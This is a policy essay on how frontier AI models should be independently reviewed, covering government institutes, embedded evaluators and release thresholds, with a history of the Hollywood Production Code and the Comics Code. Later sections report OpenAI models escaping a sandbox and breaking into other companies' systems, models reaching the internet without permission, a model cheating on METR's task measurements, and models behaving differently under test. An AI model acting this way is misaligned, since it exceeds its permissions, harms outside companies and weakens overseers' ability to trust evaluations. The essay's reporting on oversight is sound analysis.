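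The reviewer should write down which results lead to which verdict before seeing any results. Otherwise it will end up negotiating the pass mark with a company that has already scheduled its launch. It also needs a rule for disputes with the company over whether a safeguard is good enough. ARI proposes halting further development or deployment until the dispute is settled. In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether a model can go on sale, CSO Online (2026) reported. Under that proposal, Heron's developer would receive a report and could launch even if the results were poor.

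Monitoring a model after release requires incident reports, access to new versions, and protection for employees who report problems, but it comes too late if the first sign of trouble is a successful attack. ARI would also let senior federal officials order a dangerous model out of service immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### Who gains from each threshold

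A threshold based on computing is practical because a developer knows roughly how many operations a model will take before training begins. By Thomas's count, only a handful of models on the market pass 10²⁶ operations, so the reviewer's workload would be manageable. But the number of operations measures the scale of training and is a poor guide to what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers will match today's frontier with less computing. The threshold therefore favours developers who get strong results with less computing and burdens those who use a lot of it to train a mediocre model.

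Company size is another possible criterion. ARI requires a developer to have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year, in addition to passing 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's June framework, as Thomas describes it, uses a combination of firm-level financial triggers. Such tests spare start-ups and universities the cost of review, but they also exempt a small company that cheaply adapts someone else's powerful open-weight model. A revenue test would exempt a laboratory with rich investors and no customers yet. Under ARI's double condition, a developer that stopped training new models could fall below the spending threshold while its old frontier model was still in use.

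Thomas disagrees with ARI about small companies. He wants the scheme to include start-ups that develop new frontier models, so that somebody represents their interests, and thinks the cost of taking part is trivial compared with the cost of computing. This argument is plausible for fees but less convincing for delays, which could hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

Of the possible criteria, measured capability tracks danger most closely. It would cover a small model that is expert at hacking and exclude a huge one that is not. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs further testing, and the developer may learn the answer only near launch. Whoever designs the screening test also has great influence over which models are covered, since a test limited to cyber skills would miss a model that is dangerous only in biology. Thomas and ARI both treat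 the 10²⁶ threshold as a stopgap and want a capability test to replace it.

Members of an industry body should not draw this boundary alone, because it determines who pays for compliance and, in Thomas's scheme, who votes on the rules. Established developers could set the boundary low enough to impose compliance costs on smaller rivals. They could also define a frontier model narrowly enough to exclude their own next product. Thomas would have the government supervisor decide, with advice from the industry body. SAFA would reportedly set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but it has no supervisor to make that decision instead. It could ask outside experts to set the boundary and publish their reasons, though its members would be free to ignore the experts' decision.

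### The government institutes

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated theirs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and specialists from across government can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. Few private reviewers could offer such specialists and facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American laboratories as participants, but did not include Meta among the five.

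The agreements don't require anyone to follow CAISI's advice, and in May CAISI had no permanent basis in law. A government tester may also lack independence even if it takes no money from the industry, because its leaders can be removed for political reasons. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director, but the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials, who were in a dispute with Anthropic, were reportedly worried about his ties to the company.

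Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a strong technical reputation, but it too depends on developers' goodwill. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, a problem with the model's safeguards came to light. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a safeguard). UK AISI had tested a different configuration and could not properly test the launch version. The fix may have worked, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe.

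### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order that set up the present American arrangement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

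Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Public release may come later. If a developer gave Heron to selected banks and power companies for a month before selling it generally, the government could see it two months ahead of the public. The order sets no minimum, so the developer could also give the government only two days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

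The government and the developer together choose trusted partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use a powerful model to strengthen their defences before attackers get hold of it. This is sensible, but it differs from a safety review. Being classed as "covered" does not mean that a model has failed anything. The order contains no test that a model must pass, no conditions on its sale and no verdict. Under the order, the section also cannot be read as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

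The agencies met their deadline on 1 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that two days later the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them, and a detailed list of dangerous cyber tasks would help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, and unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer took part, how long the government had a model, or what happened when officials did not like what they found.

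### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI laboratories and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". These evaluators could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a few weeks before launch.

Anthropic moved first. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October the company gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. In the hard negotiations that preceded these terms, both Anthropic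 and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their assignments are much narrower, judging by the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

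| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | One run; a broader second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
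| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Few outside researchers accepted this as employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees with the most damaging information from coming forward. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently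 fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The terms do give evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the most important question. Transluce may come closer to examining this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment that would include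 how test results influence release decisions.

Neither company has announced that an evaluator can hold back a release. Anthropic compared its scheme to the government examiners who work permanently inside large American banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is comparable, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR reports to the public. If METR's staff found a serious flaw in a model and Anthropic released it anyway, they could publish their objections.

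### Choosing and paying the reviewers

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Not taking payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because a developer can decline to invite a critic back. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the report. A less scrupulous evaluator might not, and readers would have trouble telling the two evaluators apart.

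ARI has proposed the most developed answer to this problem, borrowing partly from how company auditors are supervised. The government would accredit private verifiers separately for each kind of risk, since an expert in hacking may know nothing about pathogens. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, rotate verifiers periodically, and restrict staff moves between verifiers and the companies they check. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would itself prompt scrutiny.

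ARI concedes that no healthy market of such firms exists today and that one may never emerge, so it proposes that government examiners start the work and always keep some of it. The examiners would be expensive, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year. He proposes raising the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to cut the reviewers' funding. SAFA plans to accredit auditors itself. If its members also fund it, they will be paying both the auditors and the body that decides who may audit.

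Independent review doesn't work without enough time and skilled people. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they got two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. A reviewer with a 30-day limit would also have to decide whether to rely on AI agents if a model produced records faster than people could read them.

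### Where a single review falls short

Capability tests become less useful as models improve, even to a well-staffed reviewer. When some models were too weak to carry out a cyberattack, a hacking test could separate the harmless ones from the worrying ones. Once every new frontier model succeeds, the reviewer has to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, which is much less certain than reading a score. Scores can also become ambiguous before that happens. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete and found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. A body whose rules barred release above a certain score could have passed or failed the same model by changing how it counted the cheating.

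Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Approval also goes out of date. A developer can retrain Heron a month after launch, give it new tools, or relax a safeguard that irritates customers, and sell the result under the same name. If no changes were reviewed, a developer could submit a cautious version and then sell a less cautious one. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the reviewer, so it is more practical to list the changes that require a retest, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards, and to run surprise checks on whether developers report them. The GPT-5.5 case suggests that the list should also include late repairs, since a fix made in a hurry before launch might not work.

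The hardest problem for a release-stage review is that a model can do harm before release. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then combined several more vulnerabilities to break into at least one other company's systems. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the trouble had begun two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. None of this required any action by a customer, and a review scheduled around a launch date would not have been under way when it happened.

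California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim. METR had already warned of the general risk in January 2025, when it argued that testing before public deployment does not adequately manage the dangers of AI.

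Thomas and ARI would both extend the rules to models that developers use only internally. A company starts using a new model in stages, often while still training it, so there is no single day on which to hold a review. The reviewer would need to inspect how the company contains and monitors its models throughout, which is closer to what the embedded evaluators do. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

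Mistakes in reviewing a hosted model can usually be repaired, at least in part. If Heron turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses it or switch it off. None of this works once the developer has published the weights. People will have copied them to their own machines, where they can remove the safeguards with further training, and only some companies would obey an order to withdraw the model. A reviewer should therefore test an open-weight model with the modifications its most determined user would make. The reviewer should also demand more evidence before approving its release, because a wrong refusal delays the developer by some months while a wrong approval can't be reversed.

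Thomas proposes a public registry of open-weight models that have passed publicly funded tests. American companies could deploy only listed models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. This could keep a dangerous model out of most commercial products, including a foreign model whose developer never asked for a review. It would do little to stop someone from running a downloaded copy in private.

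## The Hollywood Production Code

For about twenty years from 1934, an office run by the American film industry could keep almost any Hollywood film out of the country's leading cinemas. Its staff read scripts before shooting began, watched the finished films, and gave or refused a seal of approval. Studios could appeal a refusal, but they faced a fine if they released a film without the seal. SAFA's founders have announced neither penalties nor appeals, so this section examines how the film industry established both and how it used them.

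The office enforced the Production Code, a set of rules about crime, sex, religion and other subjects that the studios' trade association had adopted in 1930. The association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), was founded in 1922 and dominated by the major studios. Its president was Will Hays, a former chairman of the Republican National Committee. According to Flinders University, which has digitised the association's early files, the MPPDA worried most about antitrust law, because a court or legislature might force the big companies to separate making films from distributing and showing them. Regulating film content was only part of Hays's job, though it was the part that most interested the public.

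The studios already faced government censors. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that states could censor films, and in the 1920s seven states and many cities did. According to film historian Richard Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, more than 60% of US film sales came from places with official censors. Their cuts became more troublesome when sound arrived, because removing a piece of a talking picture put the voices out of sync with the lips. Producers therefore wanted firmer advice about what would pass, though they also hoped a new code would let them tackle more adult subjects.

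### Producers judging producers

The association published the Code in March 1930 but kept its enforcement procedure secret. Studios could choose whether to send scripts to the Studio Relations Committee, the association's review office in Hollywood. The office could advise changes to a finished film, but the studio decided whether to make them. If the office and the studio disagreed, a jury of production heads from the member studios settled the dispute. Every juror made films himself and might soon need a favourable verdict from the others.

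In September 1931 the association made it compulsory to submit scripts and finished films. It also let the review office appeal a jury's verdict to the association's board in New York. But the Depression had cut ticket sales by then, and daring films brought in quick money. Paramount's new head of production decided to be "as daring as possible" and signed a contract with Mae West. In MGM's comedy *Red-Headed Woman*, Jean Harlow's character sleeps her way up the social ladder and ends up rich and unpunished. Jason Joy, who ran the review office until 1932, feared that other studios would look for "ways of topping this particular picture". In 2026 Anthropic cited the same kind of competitive pressure when it dropped its pledge to stop.

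The best-known failure of the system came with *Queen Christina*, an MGM film starring Greta Garbo. The historian Thomas Doherty recounts in Reason's *A Code Is Born* (2007) that the producer, Walter Wanger, submitted his script, listened to the review office's suggestions and ignored them. In the finished film, the queen enjoys three days in a snowbound inn with a Spanish envoy. Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist and publicist who was running the office by then, told MGM to delete everything that happened in the bedroom and to keep Garbo "away entirely from the bed".

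Wanger appealed, and a jury of producers overruled Breen. *Queen Christina* had opened at the Astor Theater in New York while Breen was still pleading with the head of the studio to cut it, so even a stricter jury would have ruled too late to keep the scenes from the public.

Within two months of taking charge, Breen rejected six films, as many as the office had rejected in the previous three years. The studios gave way on four. Two producers appealed and both won, though the producer of *Bottoms Up*, a Fox musical, cut the offending scene anyway because he expected to need Breen's goodwill later. Breen still complained that he could scold and threaten but had "no real authority to stop the dirty pictures", because producers would not condemn a colleague's film.

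Maltby thinks this story is too simple. Flinders University, whose archive project he leads with Ruth Vasey, calls "pre-Code", the popular label for these years, "completely inaccurate". Good evidence supports this view. Howard Hughes had to rework his gangster film *Scarface* four times before the association and New York's censors passed it in 1932. In 1933 the office held up *Baby Face* and other films for extensive changes. Its advice had already led official censors to make 30% to 50% fewer cuts. Juries did not always protect their colleagues either, and in April 1934 one rejected an MGM *Tarzan* film.

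Reviewers under the early Code could change most films by persuasion, because most studios would rather fix a scene than fight over it. But a producer with an expensive star and a reason to hold out had a good chance of winning, and those were the films the Code's critics noticed.

### The seal and the fine

At an emergency meeting in New York on 13 June 1934, the association's board renamed the review office the Production Code Administration (PCA), put Breen in charge and gave him more staff. Every print of a film he approved would carry a certificate. The member companies agreed not to distribute any film without one, which also bound independent producers who relied on those companies for distribution.

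The board abolished the producers' jury and took over hearing all appeals. The appeals still weren't independent, because the board represented the same companies that made the films. But while a production head in California wanted his next picture to succeed, the company presidents on the board in New York also had to think about their bankers, their cinemas and Congress. Harry Warner wired his studio that anyone who disobeyed Breen would be fired, "and this goes for my brother".

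The new rules also included a $25,000 fine, worth roughly $600,000 at 2026 prices. Doherty presents it as part of the June resolution, but Maltby says that a committee of Catholic bishops asked for it afterwards and that the board agreed on 3 July without publicity. Maltby calls the fine "window dressing" and writes that the association never tried to collect it, and that trying would probably have broken the antitrust laws. His chapter ends in 1939, so the claim that the association never tried to collect is firmest for the 1930s, before studios began to defy the Code openly. Even if collected, the fine would not have put off a determined producer. Hughes claimed to have invested $2 million in a later film, *The Outlaw*, and $25,000 would have added little more than 1% to that.

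Breen's power came from the certificate, and he used it mostly when reviewing scripts. Billy Wilkerson, who edited the *Hollywood Reporter*, explained at the time that script review was attractive because a studio that had already spent its money could be ruined by cuts that would have cost nothing to make in the script. The PCA had to comment on a script within 72 hours. Its comments were only advice, because Breen could formally refuse only a finished film. But a producer who ignored them risked losing the whole cost of production if he couldn't change Breen's mind later.

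The letters about *His Girl Friday* show how script review usually worked. In August 1939 Breen wrote that the script was broadly acceptable, but he wanted the word "lousy" removed, along with any hint that one character was a prostitute. He warned that British censors would reject a character who seemed insane. He also suggested filming a substitute for a gallows scene that some states and countries would cut, and he worried about offending newspapermen. Five days later he met the producer and director, and they settled everything. The insane man became "a confused soul" and the drunken reporters were removed.

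Studios learned to bargain with the PCA. Writers put in material they expected to lose so that they could trade it for something they wanted. Breen told Jack Warner that the story of *Each Dawn I Die* was "thoroughly and completely unacceptable", and then helped to make it acceptable. Maltby describes the PCA's staff as participants in production who shared the studios' aim of getting films past censors and pressure groups without trouble. This made the staff useful, but it also meant that they were judging films they had helped to shape. An outside evaluator who works inside an AI laboratory for months could end up in the same position.

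### Why an unsealed film was bad business

The five largest studios made and distributed films and also owned cinemas. In its 1948 opinion in the *Paramount* antitrust case, the Supreme Court put their share at a little over 17% of US cinemas. But in cities of more than 100,000 people, they had interests in at least 70% of the first-run cinemas, the large houses that showed new films first. According to Maltby, first-run cinemas brought in 70% of the industry's revenue. A producer shut out of them could still show his film elsewhere, but he would have trouble recovering the cost of an expensive one.

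It is uncertain how completely the seal controlled access to cinemas. In 1946, Hughes alleged in a lawsuit that more than 90% of cinemas refused films without it, and Variety's *N. Y. Theatre Men Fear License Commr.'s Plan on 'Honest' Pix Advertising* (1946) reported that industry lawyers generally accepted a figure of 98%. Yet Judge John Bright (1946), in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, found no instance of a cinema refusing *The Outlaw* for want of a seal, and he noted that many unsealed films were playing around the country. The lawyers were predicting what would happen to a major release that lost its seal, while Bright's finding covered only the period when *The Outlaw* still had one. The unsealed films he mentioned may well have played mainly in small independent cinemas, but he didn't specify where they were shown.

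The seal also saved studios money. The PCA told producers in its letters what the Code forbade and what censors in Pennsylvania or London were likely to cut, so one review prepared a film for most of its markets. Married couples in Hollywood films slept in single beds, for example, because the British Board of Film Censors required it. Even for a studio that resented Breen, following his advice could cost less than re-editing a film for a dozen censors. Doherty adds that Eastern lenders made their loans conditional on compliance, so that a producer who planned to defy the Code might not have been able to finance the film.

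By December 1944 the association claimed, in a foreword to the Code, that all the major companies and 99% of the others worked with the PCA. The text appears in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, an annotated online edition. The association also called the service "purely voluntary". It was voluntary in that no law required a seal, but a producer without one had to do without the biggest distributors and their cinemas.

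AI developers have no close equivalent to those cinemas, although some proposals would give cloud providers a similar role. The Code worked because the companies that promised to obey it also controlled how films reached audiences. An agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would restrain those three, but each sells access to its own models directly, and none controls how Meta or a Chinese laboratory reaches its users.

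### The bishops and Washington

The board faced two outside threats when it met in June 1934. One came from the Catholic Church. In April the bishops had announced the Legion of Decency, whose members signed a pledge to stay away from immoral films. Priests handed out the pledge at Mass, and supporters took it to the queues outside cinemas. A trade paper guessed that half of the country's 20 million Catholics could be counted on to support the campaign. In Philadelphia, Cardinal Dougherty went further and told Catholics to boycott all films.

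The other threat was federal censorship. Under the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme against the Depression, the government was giving whole industries codes of practice with the force of law. Hays and two studio executives met Roosevelt at the White House in December 1933 and reportedly came out "very glum". In January Sol Rosenblatt, the official in charge of the film industry, went to Hollywood, where he said he opposed government control of film content but warned of "plenty of trouble" if the studios ignored the facts. Within a week the association formally put Breen in charge of its review office, and the trade press credited Rosenblatt's pressure.

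Doherty gives weight to both threats. Maltby accepts both but argues that the crisis was partly staged. Philadelphia had the only boycott of any size, and the organisers chose the city because Warner Bros., the last studio to resist Breen, owned many cinemas there. Receipts reportedly fell by 40%. By March, before the bishops had announced the Legion, Fox, RKO, Universal and Columbia were already showing willingness to comply. From inside the association, Breen helped to write the archbishop's speech that launched the campaign, exchanged plans with its leaders, and then sent the studio heads almost daily bulletins about the anger they faced. Maltby thinks Hays let this happen because it gave him the stricter system he already wanted without his having to confront his own members.

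The boycott probably explains why the board acted in June and why Warner gave in, since the Philadelphia campaign began after the bishops met on 20 May and the board held its emergency session on 13 June. The possibility of federal control better explains why the companies chose a strict private office over more promises of better behaviour. Nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal control by the end of 1932, and the studios feared that once Washington started to regulate films, it would also look at how they treated independent cinemas.

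The campaign was also partly antisemitic. Maltby calls Breen's letters to his Catholic allies "virulently anti-Semitic", and much of the wider agitation, among Protestants as well as Catholics, drew on the idea that an industry run by Jews had to be frightened into decency. The pressure that made the Code effective was therefore poor evidence of whether its demands were right.

In 2026 the White House also left the industry to write its own standard. But SAFA's founders have not faced an organised boycott of any company that resists. Warner's cinemas in Philadelphia lost money every night that Warner held out, whereas a possible future law costs a company nothing today.

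### Decline

*The Outlaw* tested the system while the studios still owned their cinemas. It was a Western about Billy the Kid that Howard Hughes promoted mainly with pictures of Jane Russell's chest. The Production Code Administration (PCA) refused it a certificate in 1941. Hughes appealed to the board and cut more footage over repeated screenings until its members agreed on a version that could pass. The film received its certificate on the condition that the association approve all advertising.

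Hughes broke the condition in 1943, when he opened the film in San Francisco with advertising he had never submitted, and the authorities there condemned it. Over the winter of 1945–46 he submitted material for a national release. In March he lost most of his appeal against the rejections, but he used rejected advertisements anyway. One falsely claimed "Exactly as it was filmed — Not a Scene Cut". Fearing that the association would withdraw the seal, he sued for $5 million, alleging that the whole system was an illegal conspiracy.

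Variety described the case as the first legal test of the PCA under antitrust law. Bright refused to stop the association from withdrawing the seal, writing that Hughes could not keep the benefits of the certificate while rejecting its conditions. He also thought it reasonable for members to agree not to distribute unapproved films, because the association owed the public a duty to keep films decent. That part of the opinion would support a private release standard, but it came from one trial judge on a preliminary motion.

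The seal still mattered to Hughes because his contract with his distributor, United Artists, required it. Motion Picture Herald (1946) predicted that without it the film would become "a renegade product". In July, Variety's *Johnston Office Laying-off 'Outlaw' Situation Because of Hughes' Crisis* (1946) reported that the association had been about to revoke the seal and expel Hughes when he was injured in a plane crash. The association withdrew the seal later that year, but the film kept playing. Police in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and pressure from churches elsewhere had forced cinemas to cancel bookings, but by Hughes's account the film had broken records in Richmond, Norfolk and Atlanta. Even before the big studios lost their cinemas, a rich producer with a notorious film could make money without the industry's approval.

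The studios lost their cinemas through a different case. The Justice Department had sued the major companies in 1938 over their control of the industry, and a settlement in 1940 only delayed the case. In June 1946 a trial court ruled against the companies but let them keep their cinemas. Motion Picture Herald's *Full Text of Decision in U. S. Suit Vs. Majors* (1946) reported that the remedy fell "far short" of the separation the government wanted. In 1948 the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider separation, and the studios sold or split off their cinemas over the following decade. Decree terms printed in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1951) already refer to new cinema chains formed "as a result of divorcement".

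The Supreme Court did not strike down the Code, and in 1946 Justice Department officials had told Variety that "clean and fair censorship" was a proper purpose for the association. But the Code had depended on the studios' ownership of cinemas, which the government was attacking. The new cinema companies had no studio whose relations with Breen they had to protect, and they had a reason to show any unsealed film that could fill seats.

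The law on censorship changed next. New York had withdrawn its licence for *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini, as sacrilegious. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects films as speech and that a state could not ban one for sacrilege. The decision limited governments, so the association could still refuse seals. But the studios had always defended the Code as an alternative to official censorship, which was becoming less of a threat. As state censors lost their powers, the studios also had less need for Breen's office to predict the censors' cuts.

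In 1953 the PCA refused a seal to Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue*, in which a young woman talks frankly about her virginity. The board upheld the refusal. United Artists released the film anyway, and enough cinemas booked it to make it a hit. Other producers could see that a respectable film no longer needed the seal.

It is hard to separate the effects of the cinema sales, friendlier courts and a public that no longer shared Breen's standards. *The Outlaw* had found an audience while the major studios still owned their cinemas, so the public already wanted to see forbidden films before 1953. Selling the cinemas made it easier for a film without a seal to reach that audience. But the sale cannot fully explain the Code's end, because most studios kept submitting their films for years afterwards. A seal helped them avoid disputes with the Legion, whose ratings many Catholics still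 followed, and with the censors that some states still had.

During those years the association changed the rules to keep up with what audiences wanted to see. A revision in December 1956 allowed stories about drug addiction under strict conditions. In October 1961 the association replaced a ban on "sex perversion", which had covered homosexuality, with a call for "restraint and care". It rewrote the Code heavily in 1966 and in 1968 replaced it with age ratings, as BFI's *Pre-Code* notes. The loss of the cinemas seems to have removed the association's power to punish defiant studios, while changing taste gave studios reason to defy it more often.

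### The cost of a well-enforced standard

The Code banned films about sexual relationships between black and white people from 1930 until December 1956. It also banned any treatment of "white slavery" (forced prostitution) and declared sex hygiene and venereal disease unsuitable subjects for cinemas. The studios largely obeyed, so these rules succeeded if judged by compliance, but they did more damage when the PCA enforced them well.

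Breen also used his position to keep out material the Code did not mention. The association's "industry policy" was to avoid offending anyone powerful, and his letters increasingly mixed this policy with decisions under the Code. Maltby quotes him defending the rejection of scripts that made a US senator a villain, showed police officials as dishonest, or criticised lawyers, doctors or bankers as a class. He suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in the film *Winterset* to reduce what he saw as radical propaganda. In 1936 MGM abandoned a film of Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*, a novel about fascism in America, after paying $200,000 for the rights. Critics blamed the Hays Office, though Maltby attributes the decision to commercial concerns, since foreign governments could close their markets to a studio that offended them.

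Studios followed the rules while working around them. A film could hint at an affair without showing it, so that an experienced viewer would guess it had happened but the producer could deny it. Joy had encouraged this in the early 1930s, when he wanted scenes from which a "sophisticated mind" could draw conclusions that would mean nothing to a child. This led to some very witty comedy, but it also meant that the PCA was often certifying how a film expressed an idea, while the idea itself still reached much of the audience. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a known test without removing the ability the test was meant to detect.

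The Code burdened independent producers more than the big studios. An independent who needed a major distributor had to meet a standard written by his largest competitors and take any appeal to their board. In its 1938 suit, the Justice Department alleged that the majors were using the Code to keep controversial subjects and new approaches off the screen, and so to hold back smaller companies that might have competed by offering them. The association's response suggests that the charge had some merit. According to Flinders University, the association narrowed the PCA's jurisdiction in 1939, separating rulings under the Code from other advice. Breen's staff became more careful about objecting to political films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*.

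Independent cinema owners objected to block booking, in which a distributor made them take a batch of films together. An owner who thought a film indecent often had to show it anyway. The owners had asked for federal regulation to end the practice, but the Code let Hays answer the moral complaint while the distributors kept block booking. In 1934 the owners gained only the right to cancel older films that had drawn a genuine moral protest. They kept fighting block booking in Congress and the courts, and their lawsuits helped bring about the *Paramount* case.

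Studio compliance is much easier to establish than any benefit to audiences. At the end of 1934, a *New York Times* critic thought the Legion had done filmgoers a service by discouraging cheap and stupid films. The neighbourhood cinemas that families used also recovered that year, but so did much of the rest of the economy. It was also uncertain whether films caused the harm that the Code was supposed to prevent. The Payne Fund Studies, a large research programme on children and films, found that films could stir emotions and influence attitudes, but that the effect depended heavily on a child's age and circumstances. Films mostly reinforced what children already believed. Hollywood was frightened by a journalist's popular summary of the research, which drew on its most sensational confessions.

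## Labels enforced by shops: comics, film ratings and video games

The Hollywood studios could enforce the Production Code because they owned the best cinemas. They no longer owned them by 1968, when age ratings replaced the Code, and comic-book publishers and video-game companies have mostly sold through shops they don't own. In all three industries a private body labels each product, but enforcement depends on independent wholesalers, shops and cinemas. They can refuse to stock unlabelled products, refuse to sell some labelled products to children, or ignore the labels.

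### The Comics Code

In the spring of 1954 Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which argued that children imitated what they read in comic books and grew less sensitive to violence. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on the comics industry that April and June. William Gaines, who published the horror titles of EC Comics, told the senators that a cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe was in good taste for a horror comic. The *New York Times* reported his testimony on its front page. According to the comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, the other publishers wanted a quick solution. In October they formed the Comics Magazine Association of America and adopted a code of 41 provisions.

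A publisher had to submit each comic to the association's Comics Code Authority before printing it. Besides restricting horror and crime, the reviewers cut sex and slang, insisted on respect for parents and government, and approved only comics that suited the youngest readers. An approved comic carried a seal on its cover.

The association couldn't stop anyone from printing an unapproved comic, but wholesalers could keep it out of most shops. They delivered comics to retailers along with other magazines, and they agreed to handle only titles with the seal. They probably lost little by refusing a few comics, whereas a campaign by local parents or churches could have hurt their whole business.

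Gaines refused to join until the wholesalers would not take his comics. He soon fell out with the association over a story called "Judgment Day", in which an astronaut inspects a planet where orange robots oppress blue ones. The last panel reveals that the astronaut is black. Nyberg found at least three accounts of the dispute. Gaines said in an interview that the association objected to the sweat on the astronaut's face, under a rule against ridiculing any race or religion, and that the Code's administrator, Charles Murphy, backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another version, Gaines never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway. Gaines's business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because his religion taught that only humans could think.

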